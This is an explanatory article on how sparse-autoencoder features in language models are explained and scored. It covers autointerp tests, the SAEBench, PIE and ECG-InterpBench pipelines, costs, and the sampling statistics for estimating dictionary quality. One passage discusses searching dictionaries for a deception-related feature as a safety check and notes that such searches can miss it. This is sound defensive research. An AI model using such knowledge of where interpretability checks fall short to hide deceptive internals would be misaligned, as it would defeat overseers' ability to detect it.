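# When interpretability benchmarks can replace interpreting every feature

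## Features, explanations and the problem of scale

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers break a network's internal activity into pieces that a person can understand. In language models, the usual piece is the *feature*, a pattern of internal activity that ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing in the text, such as Arabic script or legal language. Since 2023, researchers have learned to extract thousands and then millions of features, too many for anyone to read. They therefore use interpretability benchmarks, in which they score a sample of features or run a fixed set of tasks, and report a number for the whole collection. Whether that number can replace interpreting every feature depends on how researchers produce it and what they want to know.

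### Neurons, features and dictionaries

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers at each layer. Each number is the activation of one *neuron*. Most neurons are hard to interpret from what they are active on, which makes it hard to understand a layer one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

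The leading hypothesis about the cause is *superposition*. A network can represent more things than it has neurons if it gives each thing its own combination of neurons. These combinations overlap and can interfere with one another, but most things are absent from most text, so two overlapping combinations are seldom active together. Superposition may not be the full explanation, though. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts that each call for a different next word. If the neuron is on for one context only, the model predicts that word perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, but the average loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the neuron that responds to two contexts.

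A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the layer's list of activations, x, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is on the token in question. The SAE computes the activity with a simple threshold rule,

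fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ),

where training sets the weights wᵢ and the threshold cᵢ. Training minimises the squared error of the rewritten activations plus a penalty, λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x), on the total activity of the features. The penalty makes the result sparse, since the SAE lowers it by leaving nearly all features at zero on any given token. The full set of directions is the *dictionary*. Nothing in the procedure refers to meaning. That a direction so found will make sense to a person is a hope, and someone has to check it.

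Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature is active on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. No single neuron comes close to matching the feature; the most similar one is active on a mix of non-English languages. The feature is therefore a much better unit than the neuron, though still somewhat imprecise when it is weakly active.

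Researchers choose the dictionary's size. In the same study, dictionaries trained on that one small layer ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and features split as the dictionaries grew. One feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits) became three, each with a narrower role. There may be no correct number of features.

### The explain-and-score loop

An *explanation* is a short written description of what activates a feature. Language models now write most explanations and also check them.

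Suppose the feature is active on verbs of heating in any text that gives instructions. It is active on "simmer" in a recipe and on "boil" in a laboratory protocol, but inactive on "the kettle boiled" in a novel. Researchers, who do not know this yet, first run the model over a large body of ordinary text and record how active the feature is on every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used 10 million tokens for this step. Researchers then take passages in which the feature is active, mark the active tokens, and give the passages to a language model called the *explainer*. Paulo and colleagues gave theirs 40 passages of 32 tokens each. If most of the passages for the heating feature are recipes, the explainer may well return "verbs for heating food in recipes".

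To test this explanation, the researchers give it to a language model, called the *scorer*, along with a set of new passages. The scorer predicts where the feature is active without seeing the record of its true activity. The feature's *autointerp score* measures how well the predictions match that record. They match on new recipes, but on laboratory protocols the scorer predicts no activity even though the feature is active, which lowers the score.

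Paulo and colleagues found that explainers given only the passages with the strongest activity write explanations that are crisp but too narrow. With passages from the whole range of activity, the explanations cover more but tend to become vague. The choice of test passages matters just as much. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature with two unrelated triggers, mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, that is active on about 0.01% of tokens. Twenty random passages of 32 tokens would contain 0.06 active tokens on average, so they would almost certainly include neither trigger and leave the explanation untested. Researchers therefore deliberately add passages in which the feature is active, and every autointerp score depends on the mix they choose.

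### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the loop for neurons, together with the score known as *simulation*. The scorer predicts a strength of activity for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted strengths pₜ and true strengths aₜ:

r = Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)(aₜ − ā) / √( Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)² · Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² )

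The bars mark averages over the tokens. A value of 1 means that predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true strengths, and 0 means no linear relation. For example, if the five tokens in "Simmer the sauce until thick" have true strengths 8, 0, 2, 0, 0 and predictions 9, 0, 0, 0, 1, the correlation is 0.95, because the close prediction for "Simmer" outweighs the small errors on "sauce" and "thick". Real scores are often far lower. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists the first five features of one dictionary, in their arbitrary order, with scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The explanation for the feature at −0.11 is "actions performed by a subject or object", which is so broad that it would fit much of the English language.

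Simulation requires the scorer to produce a number for each token, which is a lot of work, so researchers have tended to run it on few passages. The post *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* describes an early version of the protocol that used ten passages, five with strong activity and five picked at random.

*Detection* is a simpler test. The scorer reads a whole passage and answers yes or no: is the feature active anywhere in it? Paulo and colleagues defend the simplification on the ground that an SAE feature is off almost everywhere, so that most of the variation in its activity lies between off and on, and comparatively little between weak and strong. EleutherAI, the research group where several of them work, published a version of the test in 2024 that uses 50 passages with activity, five from each tenth of the range of strengths, and 20 without. With such lopsided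 numbers plain accuracy misleads, so the group reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of passage:

balanced accuracy = ½ × ( active passages accepted / all active passages + inactive passages rejected / all inactive passages )

If 30 of the 50 active passages in the heating-verb example are recipes and 20 are laboratory protocols, a scorer that follows the explanation accepts the 30 recipes, rejects the 20 protocols and wrongly accepts one of the 20 inactive passages. It is right 49 times out of 70, or 70%. A scorer that always answered "active" without reading the explanation would be right 50 times out of 70, or 71%. Balanced accuracy ranks the two correctly, with 0.78 for the first scorer and 0.50 for the second.

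In *fuzzing*, every passage contains tokens on which the feature is active. Some passages have those tokens marked, others have roughly the same number of wrong tokens marked, and the scorer has to tell which markings are right. In "simmer the sauce until thick", a mark on "simmer" is right and a mark on "sauce" is wrong. The recipe explanation would score well here even on laboratory protocols, since a scorer who has read "verbs for heating" would accept a mark on "boil". An explanation that describes the right tokens but the wrong context can therefore score high on fuzzing and poorly on detection, which is why Paulo and colleagues advise running both.

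All three tests share some weaknesses. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but a random inactive passage rarely contains "stop", so the tests rarely reveal the error. The tests also measure only how well an explanation describes the text that activates a feature, and not the feature's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that makes the model produce words related to reputation. This effect is easy to describe, but the text that activates the feature has no simple description, and the feature's detection score is a poor 0.6. They devised a separate score for cases like this, based on switching features on and comparing the generated text.

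In measurement theory, a measurement has *reliability* if repeating it, with another draw of passages or another run of the scorer, gives the same or nearly the same result. It has *validity* if it tracks the property it is supposed to measure. A measurement can easily be reliable without being valid. If researchers tested the heating feature only on recipes, they could get the same excellent score every time and still be wrong about what the feature is. An autointerp score is a *proxy metric*, a quick measurement used in place of a laborious judgement about meaning, and a proxy should have both properties before anyone relies on it.

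### Reading everything

The alternative to trusting a proxy on a sample is *exhaustive interpretation*, which means explaining and checking every feature in a dictionary. This was briefly practical, at least for machines. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Later that year Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude explain and score most of their dictionary of 4,096 features. They excluded 168 "dead" features, which were active on none of 100 million examples, and 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. For each remaining feature, Claude received 49 short examples, wrote an explanation, and then predicted activity on 60 further examples of nine tokens each, 540 predictions in all.

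Manual interpretation never reached that scale. In the same study, one researcher rated a total of 162 features and neurons by hand, without knowing which were which. His criteria included how consistent the activity was and how it affected the model's output. Bricken and colleagues trusted his judgement more than any metric they had, but they describe the method as labour intensive.

Later dictionaries were much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, first released in May 2024, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on activity at a single middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Even at a hasty one minute per feature, a person would need about 280 years of full-time work to read all 34 million, compared with under two working weeks for the 4,096 features of the older dictionary.

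Language models can still label dictionaries of this size, though it costs money. But labeling every feature requires text that activates each one, which is hard to find. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary of 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% were never active in their 10 million tokens and that 30% were active no more than 200 times. When they switched to text closer to the model's training data, the figures fell to 1% and 15%, so some features that seem uninterpretable just have too few examples.

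### Three different questions

People who ask whether an SAE is interpretable may want to know which of two dictionaries is better overall, what a particular feature means, or whether a dictionary contains a certain kind of feature. Benchmarks suit some of these questions better than others, and much confusion comes from treating the answer to one as an answer to another.

A benchmark can most easily replace interpreting every feature when the goal is to compare dictionaries. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features from each of several methods, including SAEs, plain neurons, random directions and principal component analysis (a standard statistical way of finding the main directions in data). The SAE features had clearly higher average scores in the early layers, but the advantage had nearly vanished by the last one. In such a comparison, it hardly matters if many individual explanations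 are wrong, provided the scoring errs to the same degree for every method. But if one method tends to produce features that are easy to score for reasons unrelated to meaning, the average will favour it.

A dictionary's average score does not show what a given feature means. If the average is 0.4, an individual feature could score 0.57 or −0.11. A good score for the feature itself helps, but only for the range of activity that the test covered. Templeton and colleagues' best-known feature is called the Golden Gate Bridge feature, after the passages on which it is most active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, objects that most of the time this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, and that such names give a false sense of security. Someone who wanted to use the feature to detect talk of bridges would need to know how often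 it is active on other text, which the name does not show.

The hardest question is whether a particular feature exists at all. A safety researcher may want to know whether any feature in a dictionary relates to deception, and the average quality of the other features doesn't help answer that. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, a post that accompanied the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, calls the most ambitious version of this goal "enumerative safety", which means knowing all of a model's computations well enough to guarantee that it cannot do certain dangerous things. The post reports that its SAEs did not find all the features. Neither did those of Bricken and colleagues. When they replaced the layer's activity with what their 4,096 features could reconstruct, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer gives to its predictions, and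 larger dictionaries kept revealing rarer features. Someone who read every entry in a dictionary and found nothing about deception would therefore know only that the dictionary lacks such a feature, because the model could still have one.

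## How budgeted pipelines work and what they save

A *budgeted pipeline* is a fixed procedure that scores a limited number of features, examples or tasks and reports a summary for a whole dictionary or model. Some designers sample features, some select the features that matter for one behaviour, and others start from a list of concepts and look for the feature that best matches each. All three approaches leave most of the dictionary unexamined.

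### SAEBench: a sample of features and a set of tasks

Researchers have mostly judged new SAE designs by how accurately they reconstruct a model's activity with a given number of active features per token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an SAE could in theory reconstruct activity perfectly and still explain nothing, for example if it had an infinitely large dictionary with a separate feature for every pattern of activity. They therefore assembled eight tests and ran them on more than 200 SAEs of their own, covering seven designs and dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features.

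One of the eight is an autointerp test, similar to detection. Karvonen and colleagues run the model over 2 million tokens of ordinary text, cut into sequences of 128 tokens, and take 1,000 features that are not dead. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, both writes and scores the explanations. To write one, it receives the sequences that activate the feature most, plus others drawn in proportion to their activity, with the active tokens marked in all of them. To score one, it receives the explanation and 14 unmarked sequences in shuffled order: two with the strongest activity, two drawn in proportion to activity, and ten random ones. It predicts which of the 14 activate the feature, and the score is the share of predictions that are right.

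Suppose the explanation for the heating-verb feature is again "verbs for heating food in recipes", and three of the four active sequences are recipes while the fourth is a laboratory protocol. The scorer accepts the recipes, wrongly rejects the protocol and rightly rejects the ten random sequences, so it scores 13 out of 14, or 93%. But a scorer that rejected everything would get 10 out of 14, or 71%, so the useful range of scores is narrower than 0 to 100%. Balanced accuracy would give the two scorers 88% and 50%. The four active sequences also tend to be ones where the feature is strongly active, so the score is little evidence of what a feature does when it is weakly active.

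Most of the other tests need no explanations. They measure how well the dictionary separates concepts that people have already labelled.

*Sparse probing* uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether the subject of a biography has a certain profession or whether a document is in a certain language. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues find the feature whose average activity differs most between the two kinds of text, fit a simple classifier to that one feature, and measure the classifier's accuracy on new text. On Gemma 2 2B, the same procedure applied to single numbers from the model's own activations reached an accuracy of 0.65, and every SAE did clearly better.

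The *absorption* test looks for a flaw that the sparsity penalty encourages. Every time the word "short" appears, a word starting with S appears too. If the dictionary has a feature for "short", that feature can carry the information about the first letter as well, and the feature for words starting with S can stay off. This saves one active feature, but it leaves a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" and has arbitrary exceptions, on perhaps 5% of such words. To measure this, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on the model's own activations to find a direction for each first letter. They then identify the main SAE features for the letter and look for words on which those features account for too little of that direction. For each such word,

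absorption = A / (A + M),

where M is the amount that the main features contribute to the letter's direction and A is the amount that other features contribute in their place. Words without the problem count as 0, and the final figure is an average over the vocabulary.

For *spurious correlation removal*, they train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They then switch off the features most closely tied to gender, typically 20 of them, and test the classifier on a balanced set of people. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

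score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time, an unbiased one 90%, and the repaired one 75%, the score is 0.5. *Targeted probe perturbation* extends the idea to several classes, such as five professions. Switching off the features for "dentist" should make dentists harder to recognise without affecting how well architects are recognised, so the score is the average loss of accuracy on the targeted class minus the average loss on the others.

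*RAVEL*, which Karvonen and colleagues adapted from earlier work, tests changes to the model's answers. They copy selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The score averages how well the intended change works and how well the other facts are preserved. A method trained specifically for the task, without an SAE, scored 0.87. One of the remaining two tests measures how well suppressing features removes knowledge of dangerous biology. The other measures how much of the model's predictive ability remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activity.

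An SAE that scores well on one benchmark often scores worse on another. Matryoshka SAEs, a design that learns features at several levels of generality, reconstructed activity slightly worse than the best competing designs but did better on absorption and spurious correlation removal. As dictionaries grew, autointerp scores generally rose while absorption worsened for nearly every design. Karvonen and colleagues therefore do not combine the results into a single number, since the weights would be arbitrary.

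The disagreement between autointerp and absorption is also a reason not to rely on exhaustive interpretation. Someone who read every feature of a larger dictionary would probably find the average feature clearer than in a smaller one, but could easily miss the absorption, because the passages on which a feature is active do not show where it should have been active and was not. Manual inspection still helped to build the absorption test. Karvonen and colleagues revised an earlier measure after examining features by hand and finding cases that it missed. They also concede that the task tests cover only concepts with reliable labels, which involve a small fraction of any dictionary.

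The suite takes about 65 minutes to evaluate an SAE with 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, using a single consumer graphics card. Preparation takes another 107 minutes, but researchers can reuse it for other SAEs. The autointerp test takes nine of the 65 minutes, and the absorption test takes 26. These timings exclude RAVEL.

### Prune, Interpret, Evaluate: only the features that matter

A sample from the whole dictionary is little help to someone who wants to know how a model does one particular thing, because most of the sampled features will be unrelated to it. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) use the budget to interpret the features that contribute to a chosen behaviour. They work with *cross-layer transcoders*, which are similar to SAEs, but their features replace part of the model's computation and can add to its activity at several later layers. Their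 transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, has 524,288 features, and the one for Gemma 2 2B has 425,984.

One of the behaviours is the completion of sentences such as "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to", where the right next word is "Arthur". The other is the completion of documentation in Python code. Chen and colleagues run the model on each prompt and on an altered version of it, and give every feature f at every token t an *attribution* score:

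S(f, t) = Σₛ (Δa · Wₛ) · gₛ

Here Δa is the difference in the feature's activity between the two prompts, and Wₛ is the direction the feature adds at a later place s in the model. The gradient gₛ measures how much the result of interest, such as the model's preference for "Arthur" over "Ruby", would change if the activity at s changed slightly. A large score, positive or negative, means the feature probably matters for the result. One forward and backward pass gives all the scores for a prompt, whereas switching features off one at a time would take more than 4,000 runs. Chen and colleagues then keep only the K highest-ranking entries for each prompt.

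Because the score treats each feature separately, it can miss features that matter only in combination. For features close to the cutoff, Chen and colleagues therefore estimate a *synergy* with a sample of eight features that are safely above it:

synergy(f, g) = M(f and g) − M(f) − M(g)

M is how much of the result the features restore. A feature moves up the ranking if it adds more alongside other features than it does alone. By one measure of how closely the reduced model's predictions match the original's, 50 entries chosen this way did as well as 75 chosen by attribution alone. In one example, a feature for tokens starting with J would have missed the cutoff, but the synergy score kept it in because it strengthens a later feature for given names.

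GPT-5.2 then writes an explanation of each kept feature from 40 passages where the feature is most active, and the smaller GPT-5 mini tests the explanation in three ways. For *clarity*, GPT-5 mini writes 15 passages that fit the explanation and 15 that do not, and the score measures how well the feature's activity separates the two groups. *Purity* measures whether the explanation can be used to pick out the high-activity sentences from a set of 250 real ones. *Responsiveness* measures whether real sentences that fit the explanation activate the feature.

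At OpenAI's prices in January 2026, Chen and colleagues put the cost of explaining and testing a feature at about $0.0235. For Llama 3.2 1B, this gives the following totals:

| What researchers explain and test | Features | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Features kept for one prompt (K = 100) | 100 | $2.35 |
| All features active on one prompt | 4,188 | $98.42 |
| All features kept across 2,000 prompts | about 4,400 | $103.40 |
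| The whole dictionary | 524,288 | $12,321 |

The first two rows are upper limits because a feature that is active on several tokens of a prompt counts several times. The third row shows how much reuse saves. The same features recur across prompts, so the total for 2,000 prompts is only slightly higher than the total for all the active features of a single prompt. None of the figures include pruning, which took about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics card for 2,000 prompts.

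The features explained for $2.35 account for less than half of the behaviour. Chen and colleagues report a *faithfulness* score, the share of the model's preference for the right name that remains when only the kept features operate normally. With 100 entries and the synergy method, it averages 0.35 for Llama and 0.40 for Gemma. With 800 entries, it reaches 0.76 and 0.90. Explaining 800 features would cost at most $18.80, still much less than $98.42, and this larger budget seems closer to what an explanation of the behaviour requires.

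Small budgets also drop features whose loss doesn't show in the averages. For example, in the sentence about Arthur and Ruby, one feature marks the "and" that joins the two names. The pruning keeps this feature at K = 100 but drops it at K = 50.

The clarity of the kept features also doesn't measure how interpretable the whole dictionary is. On the Python task with Llama, average clarity was 0.77 at K = 50 and 0.64 at K = 100, so the result depends heavily on the choice of K. Chen and colleagues suspect that features relevant to a task are easier to interpret than the rest, but they compared only different ways of choosing relevant features, with no random sample from the dictionary. They present the method as removing the need for exhaustive interpretation, which is reasonable for studying one known behaviour. However, the method gives no information about features that matter only for behaviours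 nobody thought to test, and they warn against treating the pruned results as exhaustive descriptions.

### ECG-InterpBench: comparing models through matched dictionaries

Both of these pipelines evaluate a dictionary or part of one. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026) instead uses SAEs to compare six models trained on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A larger dictionary might make the model it was trained on look better, so to keep the comparison fair, Duan and Qiu trained SAEs for every model at the same five relative depths and in the same five sizes, from 768 to 24,576 features, with an average of 96 active features per recording. They used three random starting points, or *seeds*, for each combination, for a total of 450 SAEs.

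The *reconstruction* score is the share of the variation in a model's activity that the SAE reproduces, with 1 for a perfect copy:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction / total squared variation)

*Accessibility* measures whether single features track quantities that doctors use. For each of 49 ECG measurements, such as heart rate and the duration of a particular wave, Duan and Qiu select the feature with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, on a set of training recordings. They then compute that feature's correlation on recordings from other patients. The accessibility score is the average strength of these correlations over the 49 measurements. *Coverage* is the share of the 49 for which the correlation is at least 0.20. This is a low threshold, since a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in a measurement.

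A different model leads on each score. HuBERT-ECG has the best reconstruction, 0.985, but comes fifth of six on accessibility, where ECG-JEPA leads with 0.351. CARDIAC-FM has the best coverage, 0.81. So faithful reconstruction does not imply that the features match medical concepts.

The accessibility score needs no explanations, so the pipeline skips labelling. However, the score uses at most 49 features from each dictionary, and the rest are never given a meaning. The score also gives little reason to prefer SAE features to the model's original units. When Duan and Qiu applied the same selection to those units, the best ones correlated more strongly with the measurements than the best SAE features did in all six models, for example 0.42 against 0.34 for ECG-JEPA. SAE features did have an advantage when Duan and Qiu used them to change a simple readout's output for a measurement. In the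 five models that qualified for this test, changing SAE features disturbed unrelated measurements less than changing original units did.

In a repeat of the study on 100,000 ECGs from a second source, the best-matching features from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 would mean identical directions. The spaces spanned by the most active features were much more stable, with overlaps of 0.70 to 0.78. Duan and Qiu conclude that these spaces are better units than single features for interpretations that should hold across seeds. If so, many of the 24,576 features in one dictionary would not reappear in another training run, even if someone had read them all. Duan and Qiu also caution that the benchmark does not show how the heart works or whether a model is clinically useful.

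### The case for replacing exhaustive interpretation

Advocates of these pipelines point first to cost. Chen and colleagues argue that explaining every feature in a modern dictionary is infeasible and would spend much of the money on features irrelevant to the question. Their figures support the second claim better than the first. Explaining a whole dictionary costs 119 times as much as explaining the features they kept across 2,000 prompts, but still only about $12,000.

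A better argument for a fixed test is that it makes dictionaries comparable. If two teams each read one dictionary by their own standards, nobody can tell which dictionary is better, however carefully they read. A matched design also shows whether the result depends on an arbitrary choice such as dictionary size. In Duan and Qiu's study, the six models ranked in the same order on reconstruction at every size. The accessibility rankings were less stable but still similar, with a typical agreement of 0.73 on a scale where 1 means identical order.

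A fair comparison also requires the SAEs to be equally well trained. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in the post that first announced *SAEBench*, applied the same test to every design and reported that newer SAE designs suffered from much more absorption than the standard one. After they improved the training of the standard design, it had the most absorption of all. They now believe that its earlier advantage came from a large number of dead features.

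The third argument is repeatability. Karvonen and colleagues require every metric in their suite to be deterministic and run all of them from a single script, so that others can check a result or add a new SAE to the comparison years later. Human judgements are harder to reproduce. But a test that relies on a language model is repeatable only as long as that model remains available. EleutherAI found that scorers of different sizes gave different, though correlated, scores to the same explanations. A team that switches to a newer scorer therefore can't compare its results directly with the old ones, and some SAEBench scores are noisy even without such a change.

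### What falling prices change

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an open model, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Most of the saving came from dropping simulation, a scoring method that uses about 24,000 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens to score five passages. Detection and fuzzing use fewer than 800 input tokens and about 12 output tokens.

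These estimates look somewhat optimistic. Their cost breakdown appears to include only one scoring prompt of five passages per feature, while the group's full detection test uses 70 passages, which requires 14 prompts. At the same prices, the full test would raise the Claude estimate from $8,500 to roughly $58,000.

Thoroughness affects the cost per feature as much as the price of a token does. EleutherAI's $8,500 estimate works out at about 0.6 cents per feature, compared with the 2.35 cents that Chen and colleagues calculated in 2026. Chen and colleagues paid less per token, about $0.76 per million on average against roughly $3, but they used some 31,000 tokens per feature and EleutherAI used about 1,800. The two groups used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that researchers spend part of what they save on cheaper tokens on better tests.

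Even so, the argument that labelling every feature is unaffordable is already weak for a single dictionary of moderate size. At 2.35 cents per feature, labelling the 34 million features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $800,000, which is a lot for a university but not for a major AI company. If prices fell by another factor of ten, labelling that dictionary would cost $80,000, and labelling the one for Llama 3.2 1B would cost about $1,200. Rare features would still be a problem because the text that activates them would still be missing.

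The cost argument is stronger when researchers want to compare many dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues describe a grid of seven designs, three sizes, six levels of sparsity and two models, which comes to 252 SAEs with about 7.2 million features in total. At the same 2.35 cents per feature, explaining and testing all of them would cost around $170,000, compared with $5,900 for 1,000 features from each SAE. Researchers who retrained the SAEs with a different method would have to pay the full amount again, and they would learn little about averages from the extra features.

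Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the time people need to check the results, so a dictionary that a language model has fully labelled may still not have been read by anyone.

Full labelling is most useful to people looking for something specific. A random sample of 1,000 features from a dictionary of 65,536 has a 1.5% chance of containing any particular feature, so if only one feature represents deception, a safety researcher looking for it would almost certainly miss it. With a complete set of explanations, the researcher could search for "deception" and related terms, then read the few dozen features that turn up. The search would miss any feature whose explanation is wrong or too vague, but for this purpose even mediocre labels for every feature are probably more useful than excellent labels for a sample.

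## What a sample of features can and cannot show

A random sample of 1,000 features is enough to estimate a dictionary's average score closely, even if the dictionary has millions of features, but it will probably miss any particular feature. Both facts follow from basic sampling theory, which researchers can also use to work out how many features a comparison needs. A sample represents only the features it was drawn from, which are often not the whole dictionary.

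### The precision of an average

When researchers score n features chosen at random from a dictionary of N, the average of the sample will differ a little from the average of the whole dictionary. The typical size of this difference is the *standard error*:

SE = (σ / √n) × √( (N − n) / (N − 1) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the features' scores, which measures how much the scores vary. Because of the square root, halving the error takes about four times as many features. The second factor is the *finite-population correction*. It is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the dictionary, and it reaches 0 when researchers score every feature.

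If σ is 0.15, the average of a sample of 1,000 features has a standard error of 0.0041 for a dictionary of 4,096 features, and 0.0047 for a dictionary of either 65,536 or 34 million. About 95% of samples have an average within two standard errors of the true one, so researchers would know the dictionary's average to within about 0.01 in all three cases. The number of features they must sample for a precise average therefore hardly grows with the dictionary.

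A sample can also be used to estimate how common badly explained features are, unless they are very rare. If 100 of the 1,000 sampled features score below some threshold, the share among all features is probably between 8% and 12%.

### How many features a comparison needs

To compare two dictionaries, researchers need a sample from each, and both samples contribute error. They usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call the *power* of the test, and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference where there is none. The number of features they need from each dictionary is then

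n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the true difference between the averages, in standard deviations of the feature scores. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, n is about 390.

| Features scored per dictionary | Smallest difference detected with 80% power | The same difference in score if σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 standard deviations | 0.06 |
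| 150 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 390 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1,570 | 0.10 | 0.015 |

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features per method, which was enough to reveal a large advantage over neurons but not a small one. SAEBench uses 1,000 features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a study of SAEs trained for a single domain, also stops at 1,000 to limit computation. With 100 features per dictionary, researchers would miss a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations about 70% of the time, so a null result from a sample that small is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

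Comparing two explainers takes fewer features than comparing two dictionaries, because both explainers can be scored on the same features, while two dictionaries contain different ones. Some features are hard for any explainer, and subtracting one explainer's score from the other's on each feature removes most of this variation. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 196 features are enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.8, about 78 are enough.

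Large benchmarks can also show differences that aren't real. A benchmark of 200 SAEs has 19,900 possible pairs, so testing every pair with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false positives if every SAE had the same true average. Small gaps in a long ranking therefore mean little unless researchers correct for the number of comparisons.

These calculations cover only the error from sampling features rather than scoring all of them. Sampling more features doesn't reduce errors that affect every feature alike, such as those from the choice of scorer or prompt. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), such pipeline choices are the main source of variance in autointerp scores.

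### More features or more judgements per feature

Researchers with a fixed budget can judge many features once or a few features many times. If they judge n features m times each, the squared standard error of the average is approximately

SE² = σ_f² / n + σ_j² / (n × m)

where σ_f measures how much features really differ and σ_j how much repeated judgements of one feature differ. The total number of judgements, n × m, fixes the second term, but the first term shrinks only when n grows. For an average, it is therefore better to judge as many features as possible, unless adding a feature costs much more than adding a judgement. The opposite holds for anyone who needs to know whether one particular feature is interpretable.

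In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in a pilot for a study of how well people understand the features of six image models. They collected human judgements on 80 neurons of DINOv2, one of the models, and obtained an average score of 0.5555. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing 10, 30 or 60 of these neurons, 200 times for each size. The standard deviation of the average score was 0.029 for 10 neurons, 0.014 for 30 and 0.006 for 60.

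The last figure looks better than it should. Colin and colleagues call their procedure bootstrapping, which usually means that a sample can include the same unit more than once. They do not say whether they allowed this, but their numbers suggest they did not. Both sets of expected values in the table below match the reported spread for 10 units, and the rest follow from sampling theory.

| Units drawn from 80 | Reported spread | Expected if no unit repeats | Expected if units can repeat |
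|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 30 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| 60 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Two samples of 60 units drawn without replacement from the same 80 must share at least 40, so their averages are bound to be similar. The finite-population correction accounts for this, and for 60 out of 80 it halves the standard error. In a dictionary of thousands of features, the correction would be negligible, and a sample of 60 would have a standard error of about 0.013, roughly twice the pilot's estimate. Even the score for all 80 units is uncertain by about 0.011 as an estimate for a larger population.

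Colin and colleagues also kept all 80 units and reduced the number of judgements for each. The spread was 0.038 with one image and one trial per unit, 0.028 with one image and three trials, and 0.008 with ten images and one trial. These figures also understate the spread for a larger population, because every simulated study uses the same 80 units and so omits the error from choosing them. The pilot alone is therefore not a fair comparison of the two strategies. Colin and colleagues' better argument for breadth is that extra judgements make the estimate for the chosen units more precise without making those units more representative.

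The main study used 1,677 trials per model, spread over as many different features as the selection method produced. That number ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for another model. CLIP's average is therefore based on fewer features, although the number of trials is the same.

### Making human ratings cheaper

Covering many features requires each one to take little effort to judge, which is difficult when people do the judging. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues reduce that effort with two statistical techniques in *Beyond Top Activations*, a paper for the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR. Most earlier crowd studies asked people whether an explanation fits the images on which a neuron is most active. Oikarinen and colleagues instead want to estimate the correlation, over all images, between the neuron's activity and the presence of what the explanation describes.

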